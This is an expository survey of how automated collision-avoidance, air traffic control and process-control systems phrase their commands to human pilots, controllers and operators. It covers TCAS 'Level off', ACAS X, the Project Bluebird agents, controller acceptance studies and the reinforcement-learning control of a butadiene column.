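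Version 7.1 replaced the four limits with a single instruction, "Level off, level off". The pilot promptly reduces the vertical speed to zero, without waiting to reach the assigned altitude, and stays level until the system announces that the conflict is over or issues another resolution advisory.

Arino and colleagues tested the change in simulation using the risk ratio, which is the collision risk with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. Correcting the reversal fault lowered the ratio from 22.0% to 20.8%, and adding "Level off" lowered it to 20.5%. This small further improvement measures only the benefit of the new manoeuvre, because the models of pilot behaviour left out wrong-way responses, the errors that the change was meant to prevent. Levelling off avoids a problem in version 7.0, which could leave two aircraft moving in the same vertical direction, for example by having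 a pilot keep descending towards an aircraft below, but more slowly.

In November 2006, nineteen airline pilots tried both designs in a simulator, flying a return trip between Paris and Frankfurt with up to seven resolution advisories (RAs). Eighteen preferred "Level off" and one had no preference. They responded to "Level off" about as quickly and firmly as to "Climb" or "Descend", but responded to "Adjust vertical speed" more slowly and weakly than expected. One pilot, a native English speaker, responded to "Adjust vertical speed" by descending faster instead of more slowly, until the other pilot pointed out the mistake.

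### What the single instruction gave up

The four limits allowed TCAS to require no more change than was necessary. If slowing a climb to 1,000 feet per minute would keep two aircraft far enough apart, the pilot could keep climbing at that rate. Under version 7.1 the pilot has to level off instead, so the new design in effect rounds every limit down to zero, which is usually the safer direction.

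EUROCONTROL's *“Level off, level off” RA* (2014) gives a worked example in which levelling off delays a climb. An aircraft climbing to its assigned altitude of 25,000 feet gets the RA at 24,000 and levels off at 24,400. The conflict ends 40 seconds after the RA, and the aircraft resumes its climb. If a gentler limit of 1,000 feet per minute had been enough to resolve the conflict, the aircraft could have climbed about 670 feet in those 40 seconds, most of the way to its assigned altitude.

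Arino and colleagues observed that, under the gentler limits, pilots tended to keep their vertical speed in the green band until the conflict was over, even if this took them past their assigned altitude. A pilot who kept climbing at 500 feet per minute could set off an RA in the aircraft above. In simulation, "Level off" produced smaller altitude deviations and fewer RAs overall.

Stopping early could also bring an aircraft into conflict with a third one. The researchers searched six months of data from the Boston area and found 15 events with other traffic nearby in which "Level off" would have changed the outcome. None of that traffic would have caused a conflict. The new design did slightly worse only when an aircraft faced simultaneous threats, such as one above and one below, where the gentler limits had offered more options. Such encounters are very rare.

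### What pilots have done since

Some pilots overreact to the new RA. By August 2014, when at most about 20% of the aircraft that needed version 7.1 had it, EUROCONTROL had found climbing pilots who started to descend instead of levelling off, and descending pilots who started to climb. They moved the controls in the right direction but too far, sometimes climbing or descending fast enough to risk another conflict. The display may contribute, because the green band for a climbing aircraft runs from 0 down to a descent of 300 feet per minute, although the pilot is supposed to stay as close to 0 as possible.

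In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) compared resolution advisories (RAs), the collision-avoidance instructions TCAS gives pilots, with radar tracks in core European airspace. They concluded that pilots often don't follow RAs correctly. According to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, the study found that over a 12-month period pilots followed 38% of RAs correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%.

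That radar figure isn't comparable with the 4 to 7% on the A320s before the upgrade, because it includes "Climb" and "Descend" as well as "Level off" and depends heavily on how the researchers score a response. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that a second scoring method produced significantly fewer missing and opposite responses, and that data recorded on board may be needed to settle which method is better. To find out whether "Level off" reduced wrong responses, researchers would need to score the same kind of record in the same way before and after the upgrade.

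### Was it the number of levels?

The upgrade changed at least four things at once.

| | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" | "Level off, level off" |
| Possible limits | 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 ft/min | 0 ft/min |
| Green band during a climb | Above zero for three of the limits | At or just below zero |
| Manoeuvre | Slow down, often while still climbing or descending | Fly level |

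The simulator trial compared the complete old design with the complete new one, so it can't separate the effects of these changes. The A320 records help a little, because pilots rarely responded wrongly when the limit was 0, even with the old wording and three other limits still in use.

If the designers had kept only the limit of 1,000 feet per minute, pilots would have had a single target to learn, but the green band would still have been on the misleading side of zero, and many of the errors would probably have continued. If they had kept all four limits but used a voice that said "Slow your climb to one thousand" and displayed nose angles instead of vertical speeds, they might have prevented most of the errors.

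Having only one target made the command easier to word well, since two words could state all of it. The command also named something pilots do on every flight, and a familiar name helps. But the case is much stronger evidence for choosing levels that people can't easily misread than for having fewer levels.

The three gentler limits on climb or descent, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 feet per minute, are still used in another RA, "Monitor vertical speed". *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) lists it among the RAs that TCAS shares with its planned successor. The RA appears when the aircraft is already within the limit, so the pilot only has to avoid exceeding it and doesn't need to work out which way to move the controls.

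### The same instructions, chosen differently

That successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formally researching in 2009. Engineers had found the many hand-written rules in TCAS very hard to modify. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of penalties that a computer calculates in advance.

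For vertical RAs, the table describes a situation $s$ by the altitude difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the previous RA and the time left before they lose horizontal separation. The expected total cost of issuing instruction $a$ in that situation is

$$J(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} J(s',a')$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next, which allows for slow pilots and unexpected moves by the other aircraft. The minimum means that the system will also choose the best instruction, $a'$, at the next step. The computer calculates the costs backwards from the moment of closest approach. In flight, the system looks up the costs every second, averages them over the situations the aircraft might be in, and chooses the instruction with the lowest average cost. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports an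 FAA adviser's example in which not alerting the pilot costs 0.8 and levelling off costs 0.1, so the system issues "Level off".

The weights determine how cautious the system is. In another of the adviser's examples, a near mid-air collision has a weight of 1 and an alert has a weight of 0.01. Ignoring all other penalties, an alert is then worth issuing only if it reduces the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

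The designers of ACAS X kept the TCAS instructions and cockpit displays so that pilots could apply the same general training. They changed only how the system chooses among the instructions, which makes the move from TCAS to ACAS X almost the reverse of the version 7.1 upgrade.

### Tuning it for pilots

Limiting ACAS X to a short, familiar list of instructions didn't guarantee that it would use them sensibly. Holland and colleagues adjusted its penalties through nine versions over 15 months, and the first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds, which a pilot couldn't have followed even though every instruction was familiar. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. By the last version, ACAS X reversed 65 to 68% less often than TCAS.

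The penalty for a reversal works similarly to hysteresis. It is also why the table includes the previous RA, which the software must compare with the new one to detect and penalise a change.

Early versions alerted pilots less often than TCAS overall, but issued more resolution advisories (RAs) to climb or descend that forced a change of course. Holland and colleagues therefore added a penalty that increased with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. The final version issued 28% fewer of these disruptive RAs than TCAS and 50 to 59% fewer alerts overall, and the risk ratio fell from 3.60% to 1.48%. Pilots also dislike RAs that take them through the other aircraft's altitude. The first version issued 54% more of these than TCAS, but the final version issued 53% fewer.

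In one example, TCAS instructs a descending pilot to continue down through the other aircraft's altitude, then climb, then level off. ACAS X waits slightly longer and issues a single instruction, "Level off", which the pilot intended to do anyway.

These results come from simulations, including replays of more than 100,000 real encounters, in which simulated pilots responded in a standard way. "Acceptability" here mostly means fewer events of the kinds that pilots are known to dislike. The results show that designers can make a sequence of commands much calmer without changing how many commands there are, but not that real pilots will follow ACAS X more accurately.

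By October 2025, standards bodies had published the performance standards for ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners, and the FAA had issued the corresponding order for equipment makers. Flight tests had included 279 scripted encounters and nine months of ordinary flying across the United States. TCAS was still the mandated system, and Katz and colleagues expected it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrived. Other versions of ACAS X are for closely spaced parallel approaches (Xo), larger drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and rotorcraft (Xr). Katz and colleagues argue that the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 highlights the need for Xr.

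### Helicopter pilots and moving targets

ACAS Xr can command a turn to a target heading, a climb or descent, or both at once. In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (2023), Smith, Rorie and colleagues had 12 helicopter pilots fly an electric air taxi in a simulator. Most of the resolution advisories (RAs) were turns. ACAS Xr updated the target heading once in 60% of the 211 turn RAs, twice in 32% and at least three times in 6%. On average, the first target required a turn of about 64 degrees and the last about 111 degrees.

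The updates kept the pilot turning as the aircraft neared the commanded heading. In practice the displayed heading often meant "keep turning", although it looked like a final heading. Pilots who turned faster than the software expected reached the commanded heading sooner and received more updates, so they turned 95 degrees on average, compared with 83 when the automation flew the RA.

Nine of the 12 pilots complained that turn RAs lasted too long, changed too often or required larger turns than necessary. In three cases, pilots disregarded turn RAs that continued after they felt they had turned enough. Yet the pilots rated the turn guidance 4.6 out of 5 for being understandable, nearly the same as the vertical guidance. They also responded to it faster, starting to turn an average of 1.4 seconds after the RA, compared with 2.7 seconds for a climb or descent. Smith and colleagues suggest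 that pilots were quicker to turn because they received turn RAs more often and because the vertical guidance was on a separate display.

The pilots' complaints were therefore about how often the target moved and how far they had to turn, not how finely the system could choose a heading. Limiting targets to steps of 30 degrees might have made them move less often, but so might holding exact headings for longer or asking for a larger turn at the start. The study didn't compare these options.

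In *Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr* (2024), Smith and Rorie tested six helicopter pilots in a motion simulator. The pilots rated the usefulness of turn resolution advisories at 4.67 out of 5 and vertical ones at 4.50, and on average they judged the manoeuvres to be about the right size. But four of the six found the standard vertical speed of 1,000 feet per minute unacceptable and suggested 500.

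In helicopters, "Level off" caused trouble during hovering and landing approaches. With another aircraft above and the ground below, the software could rule out both climbing and descending, and often it gave no turn RA either. Pilots then received "Level off" while still heading towards the other aircraft, when they wanted to climb or descend. The instruction was as easy to understand as it had been for airline pilots, but it was sometimes the wrong thing to do.

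## Do air traffic controllers understand an optimiser that speaks in standard clearances?

Air traffic controllers have far more commands to choose from than TCAS does, but most of their commands also come in levels. A clearance, the controller's instruction to an aircraft, usually gives a round value for heading, altitude or speed. Planning software can issue commands in the same form. Controllers would then already know every command it could issue, so air traffic control is a good place to test how much a familiar vocabulary helps.

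### Headings, flight levels and speeds

Controllers give altitudes as flight levels, in hundreds of feet, so flight level 300 is 30,000 feet. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) count the choices for a single aircraft flying between airports. They list 72 headings at intervals of 5 degrees, at least 12 relative turns such as "turn left 15 degrees", and flight levels from about 70 to 450 in steps of ten. With speeds and route instructions, the total is more than 100 and perhaps close to 200.

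The 5-degree step is a convention. Rahman, Lapasset and Mothe (2021) write in *Multi-label Classification of Aircraft Heading Changes Using Neural Network to Resolve Conflicts* that controllers usually use multiples of five and tend to avoid speed changes because they waste fuel. The simulator in Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* changed speeds in steps of 10 knots.

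The step between standard flight levels makes commands easier to check, as well as making the numbers easy to say. Aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and standard levels are ten flight levels, or 1,000 feet, apart. Two aircraft flying level at different standard levels are therefore separated, and a controller can check this by comparing two numbers. With steps of 500 feet, neighbouring levels would be too close together.

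Rounding makes clearances less precise. An ideal altitude of 34,600 feet becomes 34,000 or 35,000. A heading rounded to the nearest 5 degrees can be wrong by 2.5 degrees, which puts the aircraft 2.6 nautical miles off its planned path after 60 miles. If the plan was to pass another aircraft at exactly 5 miles, the rounded heading may bring the two illegally close, so the software has to check it again or plan a wider margin.

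A continuous trajectory also loses its shape when it is converted into clearances. An optimiser may plan a long curve with dozens of tiny turns, but a controller has time to give a pilot only a few straight legs. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, say that optimised paths often look erratic to controllers even when the paths meet every mathematical constraint, and that they are harder to express in standard radio phrases.

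### Merging small turns into one instruction

Software can also use standard clearances in a way no controller would. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train software to steer two simulated aircraft along their routes. It could tell each aircraft to turn 10 degrees left or right, or give no instruction. With no penalty for frequent instructions, it issued an average of 113 in 30 simulated minutes, often turning an aircraft left and then back to the right.

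The researchers added a penalty for acting again within a minute, and the average fell to 14.5. The penalty was smallest when instructions came back to back, so the automated controller learned to issue them in bursts. It made one large turn by issuing seven consecutive commands to turn right 10 degrees.

They then merged the bursts using a method they call action-stacking. After each command, the software updates the aircraft's assigned heading and runs the trained controller again before the simulated aircraft have moved. It keeps adding turns in the same direction until the controller chooses to do nothing or switches to the other aircraft. The seven small turns become "turn right 70 degrees". Stacking cut the average to 7.2 instructions. A controller trained with a longer list, which allowed turns of up to 90 degrees, averaged 6.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

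The aircraft turned in multiples of 10 degrees throughout, so the drop from 113 instructions to 7.2 came from issuing them less often and grouping them, not from coarser headings. The result looks much more like the way a human controls traffic. No controllers took part, so whether they would find it easier to follow is untested.

### Grading software like a trainee

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It has produced two programs that control simulated traffic. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and flight levels, then adjusts them with an evolutionary algorithm, searching for paths that are safe and efficient and that end at the required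 exit level. Both programs receive the same information and issue commands through the same software interface.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assessed AI agents against a version of the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainees. Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that the researchers had held back for testing. An instructor watched, graded each skill on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and marked each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs "satisfactory" in every skill to pass.

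The researchers left out communication, which trainees normally have to demonstrate, because the programs sent their clearances electronically. The grades therefore don't show whether the clearances were easy to say over the radio or to understand.

To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and some by software. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all graders rank the runs identically, was 0.64, and the average rank correlation between graders was 0.59. Both were well above the values from randomly shuffled scores. Instructors agreed about as closely when grading the software as when grading the trainees. This agreement is reasonable, but a grade based on three exercises could still depend partly on luck.

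| Marked satisfactory? | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Coordination means handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level. Falcon did this perfectly because its developers had made the exit level a constraint, while Hawk missed several coordinations. In the individual exercises, Hawk scored better than Falcon on controlling. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues attribute this to Hawk's rules, which produce techniques that instructors recognise. They say Falcon is more likely to choose a highly optimised path than an orderly, repeatable one.

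The developers used the instructors' comments to make Hawk identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position ahead of time. By August, its planning and controlling were satisfactory. The changes the developers describe concern when and why Hawk issues clearances, not which clearances it can choose.

Safety remained unsatisfactory even though neither program let aircraft get too close in the assessed exercises. Trainees have to ensure separation, meaning that aircraft would stay apart even if nobody issued another instruction. An aircraft cleared to climb to 1,000 feet below another one will level off there and remain safe if its radio fails, but an aircraft on a heading that is safe only if someone later turns it back will not. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. The number in a clearance such as "turn left heading 270" does not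 show whether the clearance is safe to leave in force.

### Why was Hawk easier to follow?

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study in which controllers watched both programs and commented aloud on what the programs were doing. For a selected aircraft, the screen listed recent clearances and highlighted the other traffic that the program treated as relevant. It also drew Falcon's planned paths, but showed none for Hawk, which doesn't plan beyond its next clearance.

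The controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans, but one said the display was "a lot to interpret". When Falcon plans a path for one aircraft, it may also adjust the paths of all the aircraft that affect that one, so a controller may have to study several plans to understand one turn.

Hawk also puzzled the controllers. It kept one aircraft on an assigned heading when, in their view, any competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. They also thought Hawk was too cautious about a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, because the speed difference was only 12 knots. They could understand both clearances as instructions but questioned why Hawk had given them.

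A shared vocabulary was therefore not enough to make the two programs equally easy to understand. The order of clearances, their purpose and their resemblance to techniques controllers have learned probably matter too, but the study can't separate these influences. The displays also differed, so some of the difficulty with Falcon may have come from seeing so many paths at once. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't give the number of controllers. They relied on comments and didn't test whether anyone could predict the next clearance.

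The comparison also doesn't show that standard clearances are useless, because both programs used them. We don't know how much harder Falcon would have been to follow if it had issued headings such as 273.4 degrees.

### Grouping clearances into manoeuvres

Kent and colleagues are developing another program within Project Bluebird, called Mallard, that stores each clearance with its purpose. Its basic unit is a "planned action", which consists of a condition that triggers it, a clearance, and a condition that shows the aircraft has completed it. One planned action might tell an aircraft to rejoin its route once it has passed another aircraft. Because the trigger depends on the aircraft's positions rather than the time, the plan still makes sense if wind delays either aircraft.

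Mallard joins planned actions into manoeuvres, manoeuvres into a flight plan for each aircraft, and flight plans into a plan for the whole sector. For example, when two aircraft approach head-on at the same level, in a "lateral offset" each moves to a parallel lane on its left until they have passed, then rejoins its route. A controller who knows the name of the manoeuvre can make sense of all four clearances at once, and can anticipate the last two after seeing the first two.

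The lanes are a coarse set of choices. They run 3.5 nautical miles to either side of the main route, which puts the two aircraft in the example 7 miles apart. Satellite navigation should keep each aircraft within 1 mile of its lane, leaving at least 5 miles between them. If the radio fails, the aircraft continue along lanes with known spacing, whereas an aircraft on an assigned heading might fly into other traffic.

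When Mallard finds a conflict, it tries a ranked list of standard solutions, such as a lateral offset, a descent or a climb. For each one, it simulates the sector up to an hour ahead, and it accepts the first complete plan that is safe. It also checks what would happen if nobody could contact the aircraft for 15 minutes. If it needs more than three successive changes to resolve all the conflicts, it abandons that line of search. If every option fails, it alerts a human controller and moves the aircraft to unoccupied flight levels.

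UK controllers and instructors who went through examples with the developers said that Mallard's logic broadly matched their own reasoning. This feedback is encouraging, but it comes from a design review, and the developers have run only a few test scenarios. No study has compared how well controllers understand Mallard with how well they understand Hawk or Falcon. Mallard also needs airspace with suitable lanes.

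### Would controllers accept their own solutions?

A controller may understand a clearance and still prefer another. The MUFASA project tested how much this preference matters by showing controllers their own earlier solutions as if automation had produced them. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) gives an early account, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment in full.

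Sixteen controllers in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. All aircraft flew at the same altitude, so the controllers could change only headings and speeds. About three weeks later, they had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggested solution. Half the suggestions were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions. The others were a colleague's solutions, which also worked but moved a different aircraft, used a different kind of clearance or turned the aircraft the other way. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed its points, and the controllers reported that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

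The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Both kinds of suggestion used headings and speeds on the same display, so the difference came from the strategy, not from how finely the commands were divided.

However, acceptance is a doubtful measure of understanding. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, so traffic level affected acceptance nearly as much as being shown their own solutions did. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the suggestions fully. The researchers had also told them that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, so the experiment doesn't show whether a familiar strategy would help a controller catch a bad suggestion or make it easier to miss.

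### Why did they reject a quarter of them?

The controllers rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions. Westin and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to find out why. They considered three explanations: controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, distrust advice from a machine, or fail to see from the display why a solution made sense.

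Westin and colleagues tested consistency by having each controller solve the same conflict four times without being told that it was repeated. They compared the solutions in four ways, including which aircraft the controller moved and whether it passed in front of the other or behind. Ten of the 14 controllers were consistent all four times on at least one of these measures, and everyone was consistent at least three times. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin to choose between "in front" and "behind" would make the same choice at least three times out of four in 62.5% of cases.

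The test for distrust of machines was inconclusive. Five experienced controllers received the same kinds of advice, labelled as coming from a person or from automation, and together rejected only one of 20 suggestions. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and closer to what they would have done. Two participants said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with, which is another reason not to treat acceptance as evidence of understanding.

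The nine trainees tried two displays. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed all the safe combinations of heading and speed. They said the fuller display made the reasons for a solution easier to understand, but it made no difference to how many suggestions they accepted. They accepted 77.8% of suggestions based on their own style and 66.7% of the others. With only 36 suggestions, that difference was not statistically significant.

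Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three explanations, though the study didn't prove it. Westin later analysed the manual solutions from all his experiments and found that controllers were fairly consistent about the broad plan, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind another. They were inconsistent about whether to turn the aircraft left or right, and about the exact heading. If the same controller chooses 035 one time and 040 another, a solution can match the controller's strategy without matching the exact heading.

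### When the optimiser did better

The numbers did matter in a later project, MAHALO, because they determined how far apart the aircraft would pass. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. (They report 34 participants, two of whom had faulty data. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give totals of 35 and 36 for the same project.)

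Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, the software suggested three kinds of heading: one based on that controller's own habits, one based on the group's, and one from an optimiser that ignored human preferences. The researchers had hoped to learn the personal headings automatically, but each controller had supplied too few examples, so the researchers worked them out from patterns in that controller's earlier choices.

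Controllers could accept a suggestion, adjust the heading by a few degrees, or make a larger change. The table gives the average change they made, in nautical miles, to the distance at which the aircraft would pass in one of the two conflicts. A smaller number means they changed the suggestion less.

| | Personal | Group | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

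The Italian controllers changed the optimiser's suggestions least and agreed with them most. The Swedish controllers changed the personal suggestions least, although the differences between individual pairs of conditions were not significant for this conflict. For the other conflict, they clearly agreed more with the personal and group suggestions than with the optimiser's.

The optimiser behaved differently in the two countries, which may explain the contrast. For the conflict in the table, its target separation was 6.6 miles in Italy and 10.7 miles in Sweden. Controllers generally responded better when the target was close to the separation they preferred. They could therefore respond well to an optimiser that didn't imitate anyone, provided it chose a separation they considered sensible.

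This is also the best evidence here that steps can be too coarse. A 5-degree turn moves an aircraft about 1.7 miles sideways over 20 miles of flight, about the size of many of the changes in the table. Controllers limited to 20-degree steps would often have been unable to get the distance they wanted. MAHALO didn't vary the step size, so this is an inference from geometry.

Explanations made no consistent difference. The researchers compared a plain heading line, a diagram of the safe headings, and the same diagram with a written explanation that gave the target distance. Controllers were, if anything, less favourable with more information, perhaps because they could see more easily that the target differed from their own. That could be an improvement if it helps people reject advice for good reasons.

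Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that automation needs little transparency as long as it does the right thing, but a controller needs some way to tell when the automation has stopped doing so. Their suggestion that controllers should be able to set their preferred separation distance has better support.

### Solutions that were awkward to carry out

Practical considerations can outweigh strategy for controllers. In August 2012, NASA tested a tool that suggested solutions to conflicts on request. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, analysed six 40-minute runs in which five experienced controllers handled about 50% more traffic than normal at the time. Half the aircraft could receive clearances by data link, and the controllers had to speak to the rest by radio.

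The controllers accepted 46% of the 258 usable solutions the tool displayed and rejected the rest. Yet they rated their confidence in its solutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average. Homola and colleagues searched the logs for circumstances that might explain the rejections.

| Circumstance | Rejected | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft to be moved could be reached only by radio | 74% | 47% |
| Another controller was responsible for that aircraft | 75% | 51% |
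| The conflict would occur outside the controller's sector | 67% | 45% |

Controllers could send a solution directly to an aircraft with data link. For other aircraft, they had to read out the clearance and then enter the new route in the computer. Moving another controller's aircraft required coordination, and controllers could leave a conflict in the next sector for someone else. These reasons are plausible, but they are inferred from patterns in the logs, and the circumstances may have overlapped. One controller also tended to accept the tool's solutions, while another tended to reject them.

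The researchers then reviewed recordings of all 140 rejections to see what the controllers did instead. Most often, they tried moving the other aircraft. The next most common responses were to change the type of solution, for example from a turn to a change of altitude, and to let the conflict continue until the aircraft passed to another controller. Rounding the suggested heading or altitude would not have produced any of these alternatives.

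## What have process plants and cooling systems shown?

Operators in process plants can also reject the software's decisions, usually by switching it off. Many work with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly predicts how the process will respond and computes the next adjustments to many variables together. An early version appeared around 1980, so plants have decades of experience with software that changes several settings at once, often by small amounts that aren't round numbers. Some plants and cooling systems now use reinforcement learning for similar work, and researchers are trying language models.

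None of the companies or researchers ran the same controller with both coarser and finer commands, so their work doesn't show what a different step size would have done. It does give some idea of what operators find hard to follow.

### Why operators switch MPC off

*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways operators can respond poorly to a controller that performs well. Some turn it off whenever they don't understand one of its moves, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand all responsibility to it and then blame it for every problem.

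Their example is a paper machine, in which steam dries the paper in stages. Sensors measure moisture partway through, at the size press, and at the reel, where the paper comes off. With two separate control loops, the steam in dryer section 4 controls moisture at the size press and the steam in section 5 controls it at the reel. When a disturbance pushes both off target, the first loop recovers, but the second reaches its upper steam pressure limit and the paper at the reel stays too wet. MPC responds to the same disturbance by raising the steam in section 4 further, which makes the paper too dry at the size press but brings it closer to target at the reel.

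An operator who is used to separate loops may think that the controller has overreacted. Some invented numbers show why it hasn't. Suppose that the paper is on target at the size press and 2 percentage points too wet at the reel, with the section 5 steam already at its limit. Extra steam in section 4 that dries the paper by $x$ points at the size press also dries it by $0.5x$ at the reel. If the controller minimises the sum of the squared errors, it minimises

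$$x^2 + (2 - 0.5x)^2$$

which is lowest at $x = 0.8$. The paper is then 0.8 points too dry at the first sensor and 1.6 points too wet at the second, and the total falls from 4 to 3.2.

If the section 4 steam is restricted to levels that each change the moisture at the size press by a full point, the best choice is $x = 1$. The total is then 3.25, only slightly worse than without the restriction. But the levels don't help the operator much. The paper at the size press is still too dry, by 1 point instead of 0.8, and the reason is still a steam limit elsewhere in the machine.

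Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the controller's predicted path for the process, highlighting the limits that keep a variable off target, and discussing examples like this one in advance. These measures explain the moves without making them coarser. Forbes and colleagues also suggest dividing one large controller into several smaller ones. When operators take a variable out of a large controller, it recalculates everything else and may unexpectedly move other equipment. Smaller controllers are easier to predict, although they can't optimise the whole process together.

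Engineers already give up some precision in MPC to make its models easier for people to check. According to Forbes and colleagues, they commonly describe each part of the process with a simple model of three numbers: how strongly it responds, how long it takes to start responding, and how quickly it then changes. A more complicated model might fit better, but someone who isn't a control specialist can judge whether these three numbers are plausible. The argument for levels is similar, but it concerns the commands rather than the model.

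Most of the evidence on why operators switch MPC off comes from the experience of people who install and maintain it. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* (2020), give two common reasons: the controller's move differed from what the operator would have done, or the operator didn't understand it. They take these reasons from Forbes and colleagues, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also note that few studies have tried to measure the difficulties systematically. Nobody seems to have counted how many switch-offs followed an odd-looking number and how many followed a move in an unexpected direction.

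### Would rounding the tables help?

Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied what operators have to know and decide when they supervise MPC in *The MPC elucidator*. They found that existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor the controller, diagnose problems or adjust it.

Guerlain and colleagues redesigned the display around two principles. Representation aiding means drawing the data so people can see important relationships, such as how close a variable is to its limit, instead of working them out from digits. Workspace management means organising the screens so operators can find what they need for a task without hunting through pages. They concluded that good interface design can make advanced automation much simpler to operate and help people understand better how it works.

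Rounding every number in the old tables would have made them quicker to read, but the operator would still have had to search the same pages, and a rounded table doesn't show which limit is constraining which variable. This was a design case study, though, and it didn't compare rounded tables with exact ones.

Researchers could make such a comparison on the testbed that Ranjan and Kaisare built. It simulates two chemical reactors and a separator, with nine measurements and nine valves. The reactors turn a raw material into a useful product, but at high temperatures some of the product turns into an unwanted by-product. MPC chooses temperature setpoints to keep the product's composition right, and ordinary control loops try to hold those temperatures. The work is divided the same way in the chilled-water example.

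A person supervises the plant through screens like those in a real control room. An extra screen lists the controller's actions in a table, much like the displays that Guerlain and colleagues criticised. The software records every keystroke and mouse movement, and researchers can add eye trackers or sensors for brain activity. Researchers can also introduce disturbances and equipment failures, including some that make the controller's actions completely wrong.

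Ranjan and Kaisare designed the testbed to study operators' skills, training and displays, but a researcher could also use it to compare setpoint formats. Half the participants would get temperatures in tenths of a degree and the other half in steps of 5 degrees, with the same faults and equally frequent changes in both groups. If the second group caught more of the wrong commands without rejecting more good ones, that would be direct evidence that levels help operators supervise.

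### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber manufacturer, has let a learned controller run part of a chemical plant since 2022. It operates a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the amount of liquid in the column steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation, including more advanced process control, had been unable to take over this work. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, sponsored Control Global's coverage.

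Yokogawa and ENEOS first trained the controller on a simulation of the plant. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour and resumed training if they found it difficult to explain or couldn't see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommended valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said at a Yokogawa conference that this long review helped operators understand and trust the controller.

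The controller then ran the column by itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said that nobody took over manually during that time and that all the butadiene the column produced met its specification.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The unbroken run therefore doesn't show that the operators were comfortable with what they saw.

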